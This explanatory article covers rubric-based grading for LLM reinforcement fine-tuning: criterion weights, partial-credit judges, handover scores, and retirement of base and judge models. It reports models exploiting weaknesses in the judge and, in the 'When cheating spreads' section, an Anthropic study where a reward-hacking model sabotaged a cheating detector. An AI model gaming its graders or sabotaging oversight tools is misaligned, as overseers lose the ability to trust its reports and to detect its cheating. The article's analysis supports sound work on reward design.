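A rubric is a list of criteria, usually with a weight for each. In the recipe from Thinking Machines Lab's *Rubric-based Grading for LLMs*, a judge scores each criterion separately, and the program adds up the results.

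Tasks with checkable answers need little reward design. If the answer to an invoice question is a number, the customer only needs to compare it with the right number. This reward is sparse, but a model that already gets some answers right will earn it often enough to learn. Thinking Machines Lab demonstrates its recipe on simple addition, using a judge that checks whether the model's sum is right. The average score on test questions rose from 0.354 to 0.994 within 60 training steps.

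The providers also help with the grader. AWS supplies seven templates for reward functions, and its *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models* mentions guided ones for following instructions and checking formats. OpenAI's guide lists conditions for using the method. Specialists working independently should arrive at the same answer. The model must already succeed sometimes, because it can't improve from a success rate of 0%. It should also be hard to score well by guessing.

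Most of these conditions concern the task, so a domain expert can check them, but it is easy to overlook that a model can score points by guessing. OpenAI's example trains a model to answer questions about a fictional company's security policy with "yes", "no" or "needs review" and an explanation. The label and the explanation each count for half of the score. Two of the three sample training questions have the answer "yes", so a model that always answers "yes" earns an average of 2/3 × 0.5, or about 0.33, from the labels alone. OpenAI includes these questions only as an illustration and recommends balancing a real data set so that no label dominates.

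In *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS is more optimistic and advertises accuracy gains of "up to 66% on average" over the untuned model. Because this figure is a maximum, it gives new customers little idea of what to expect. It also doesn't show how many graders rewarded the wrong thing.

### A polite reply with the wrong answer

Customer support is harder to grade than addition. Suppose a company wants a model to answer complaints, and a manager writes a rubric that gives 0.3 for a polite tone, 0.3 for following the company's standard format, and 0.4 for solving the customer's problem. The rubric looks sensible because the most important criterion has the largest weight.

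A customer writes that the company has charged her twice. The reply "Second charge refunded. Allow five days." solves the problem but has no greeting and sounds curt, so it scores 0.4. Another reply thanks her warmly, apologises and follows the format perfectly, but tells her to reinstall the app, which doesn't solve the problem. It scores 0.3 for tone and 0.3 for format, a total of 0.6.

Many training algorithms compare each answer's score with the average score for the same prompt. If a grader gives a polite wrong reply 0.6 and a curt right one 0.4, and the model writes the wrong reply three times and the right one once, the average is (3 × 0.6 + 0.4)/4 = 0.55. The wrong replies score above the average and the right one scores below it, so training makes the right reply less likely.

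A reply that is polite, well formatted and correct still scores 1, so the policy that is best under the rubric is also best for the task. The rubric's flaw matters when the model can't find the solution. Many published driving rewards had the same flaw.

The obvious correction is to give the solution more weight than the other two criteria together. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the curt right reply scores 0.6 and the polite wrong one 0.4. But this works only if the judge gives either full credit or none for the solution. The judge in OpenAI's security example uses five levels: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Suppose a similar judge gives the curt reply 0.75, because it leaves out some details, and the wrong reply 0.25, because it at least concerns the customer's account. The wrong reply then wins again:

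| Formula | Curt and right, all-or-nothing judge | Polite and wrong, all-or-nothing judge | Curt and right, five-level judge | Polite and wrong, five-level judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 tone + 0.3 format + 0.4 solution | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 tone + 0.2 format + 0.6 solution | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 tone + 0.1 format + 0.8 solution | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| solution × (0.6 + 0.2 tone + 0.2 format) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

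To find the weight $w$ the solution needs, compare what the right reply gains on that criterion with what it loses on the other two:

$$w\,(0.75 - 0.25) > 1 - w \quad\Rightarrow\quad w > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

OpenAI recommends scores that rise smoothly as answers improve, because the algorithm can then learn from small changes. But partial credit also narrows the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers, so companies have to set the grader's weights to compensate.

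The last row of the table avoids this by multiplying, so tone and format count only to the extent that the reply solves the problem. OpenAI's combined graders allow such formulas. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI software, gives an example in *Rubrics* in which three checks on a piece of code have weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The first is a gate that requires the code to compile, but in a weighted sum, failing it lowers the score by only 0.2. A customer who wants a criterion to be decisive therefore has to multiply by it.

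The manager also needs to score replies in which the model says it can't solve the problem and passes it to a colleague. Under the multiplied formula with an all-or-nothing judge, such a reply scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, so the model loses nothing by guessing. Suppose the manager instead gives a polite handover a total score of $h$. A polite guess that is right with probability $p$ scores $p$ on average, so guessing scores higher than handing over whenever $p > h$. Raising $h$ from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore raises the probability of being right above which the model does best to guess from 50% to 90%.

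The manager can judge better than a programmer how many wrong answers are acceptable. But if the model solves only half of the problems at first and $h$ = 0.9, it earns more by handing over every problem than by trying to solve them, and it may never learn to solve the rest. A car trained with a very high crash penalty may stay parked for the same reason.

### Scores that rise without better answers

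A rubric with the right weights can still fail if its judge scores answers badly. OpenAI warns customers that a model in training sometimes learns to exploit weaknesses in the judge, which might give too much credit for confident wording. The manager may not notice this in the few dozen answers she reads, but a run like the one in OpenAI's log produces about 10,000. If one answer in 100 initially has the wording that misleads the judge, training will reinforce about 100 answers with undeserved scores, and more as the wording spreads.

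The score on the test prompts can't reveal the problem, because it comes from the same grader. OpenAI's service also keeps the three versions of the model with the highest test scores, which may be the ones that exploit the grader most. In the log, the test score seems to be based on only 20 answers, so one answer can move it by up to 0.05. OpenAI advises customers to have experts evaluate some answers as well. A model that has exploited the grader will get low scores from the experts despite its high scores from the grader.

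OpenAI also recommends that customers test the judge before training by checking whether it ranks several answers the same way experts did. Muslimani and colleagues' Trajectory Alignment Coefficient uses the same kind of comparison. In the support example, comparing just two replies would reveal the problem with the first set of weights.

Besides the addition task, Thinking Machines Lab's rubric recipe includes a program that trains a model on a public collection of rubrics for general conversation. The reward rises steadily, but the company warns that "there is no guarantee that the model is actually better" and suggests that the judge may need training too.

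These warnings to customers don't include measurements of how often graders fail. Those measurements come from laboratory experiments, where researchers choose the tasks and know the right answers. For example, *SpecBench* found a gap between scores on visible and hidden tests, which is a good reason for customers who grade code with tests to keep some of them out of training.

Some laboratory results favour rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* compared them with judges that give each answer one overall rating. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, which may partly explain the larger gain there.

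*Chasing the Tail* (2025) gives a reason to prefer rubrics to a reward model, a network trained to predict scores from examples. Excellent answers are rare in a model's own output, so researchers may take them from a stronger model. A reward model trained on these may learn their superficial features instead of what makes them good. The paper proposes having a language model use the strong examples to write a rubric for each prompt. A manager can also read a rubric and object to it.

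### When cheating spreads

Learning to exploit a grader may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks they knew a model could cheat on. The tasks came from Anthropic's own model training.

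At about the same point that the model learned to cheat, its behaviour worsened in tests unrelated to the coding tasks. When the researchers asked it to work on a program for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the program in 12% of attempts, though the training had never rewarded sabotage.

One of the most effective remedies was to tell the model, in its training instructions, that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated on the coding tasks, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers suggest that, without this instruction, the model had come to associate cheating with bad behaviour in general.

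The experiment shows that a customer should test a tuned model on more than the task it was tuned for. OpenAI checks tuned models before release in 13 categories, such as hate, violence and illicit advice, but none of them covers cheating or sabotage. The experiment doesn't show that a faulty support rubric will produce a model that commits sabotage, because the researchers had taught the model how to cheat and picked tasks that made cheating possible, and a customer's tuning job is usually shorter and narrower.

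### When the base model retires

A tuned model consists of changes to one base model, and the customer can't simply transfer them to another. When the provider retires the base model, the tuned version usually goes with it. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its generally available models. In April 2026, about a year after releasing o4-mini, it announced that it would retire the model and recommended as a replacement a newer model without the customer's tuning.

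Tinker also replaces models quickly. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Deprecations* listed 20 base models for retirement on 12 June 2026 and advised customers not to depend on any one model. A customer who has tuned an open-weight model and kept a copy can keep running it elsewhere, but has to arrange the computing power.

The customer can reuse the examples and the rubric to tune the new model, and so is much better off than an owner whose robot needs a new reward. But the new model is a different learner, and the old reward may not suit it, as in the Hungry-Thirsty task. A more capable model might also find weaknesses in the grader that the old one did not. Or it might already earn the maximum score, in which case OpenAI notes that tuning is no use, and the customer can save the money.

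The provider can also shut down the model used as a judge. OpenAI allowed nine models as judges for fine-tuning, and scheduled four of them to shut down on 23 October 2026, one on 11 December 2026, and the other four on 14 January 2027. A new judge with the same instructions may be stricter or more lenient, so the reward can change even if nobody edits the rubric. The customer can check for this by having both judges score the same stored answers before the old one shuts down.

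A warm start is possible if the base model stays the same and only the customer's business changes. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, written by an outside user who tried the service, reports that the service could continue training a model it had already tuned. If customers begin asking about a new product, which is a state shift, the manager can keep the rubric and add examples with reference answers. A decision to give store credit instead of refunds is a reward shift, and the old grader will mark the correct new answer as wrong.

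A company can easily miss part of such a change because a grader can contain the same information in several places. In OpenAI's security example, the judge's instructions include the company's entire policy and scored sample answers, and the data set holds a separate reference answer for every question. The policy doesn't mention encrypting data in transit, so the reference answer to the question about it is "needs review". If the company adds this encryption and updates only the policy, a model that correctly answers "yes" still gets no points for the label and may lose some for the explanation.
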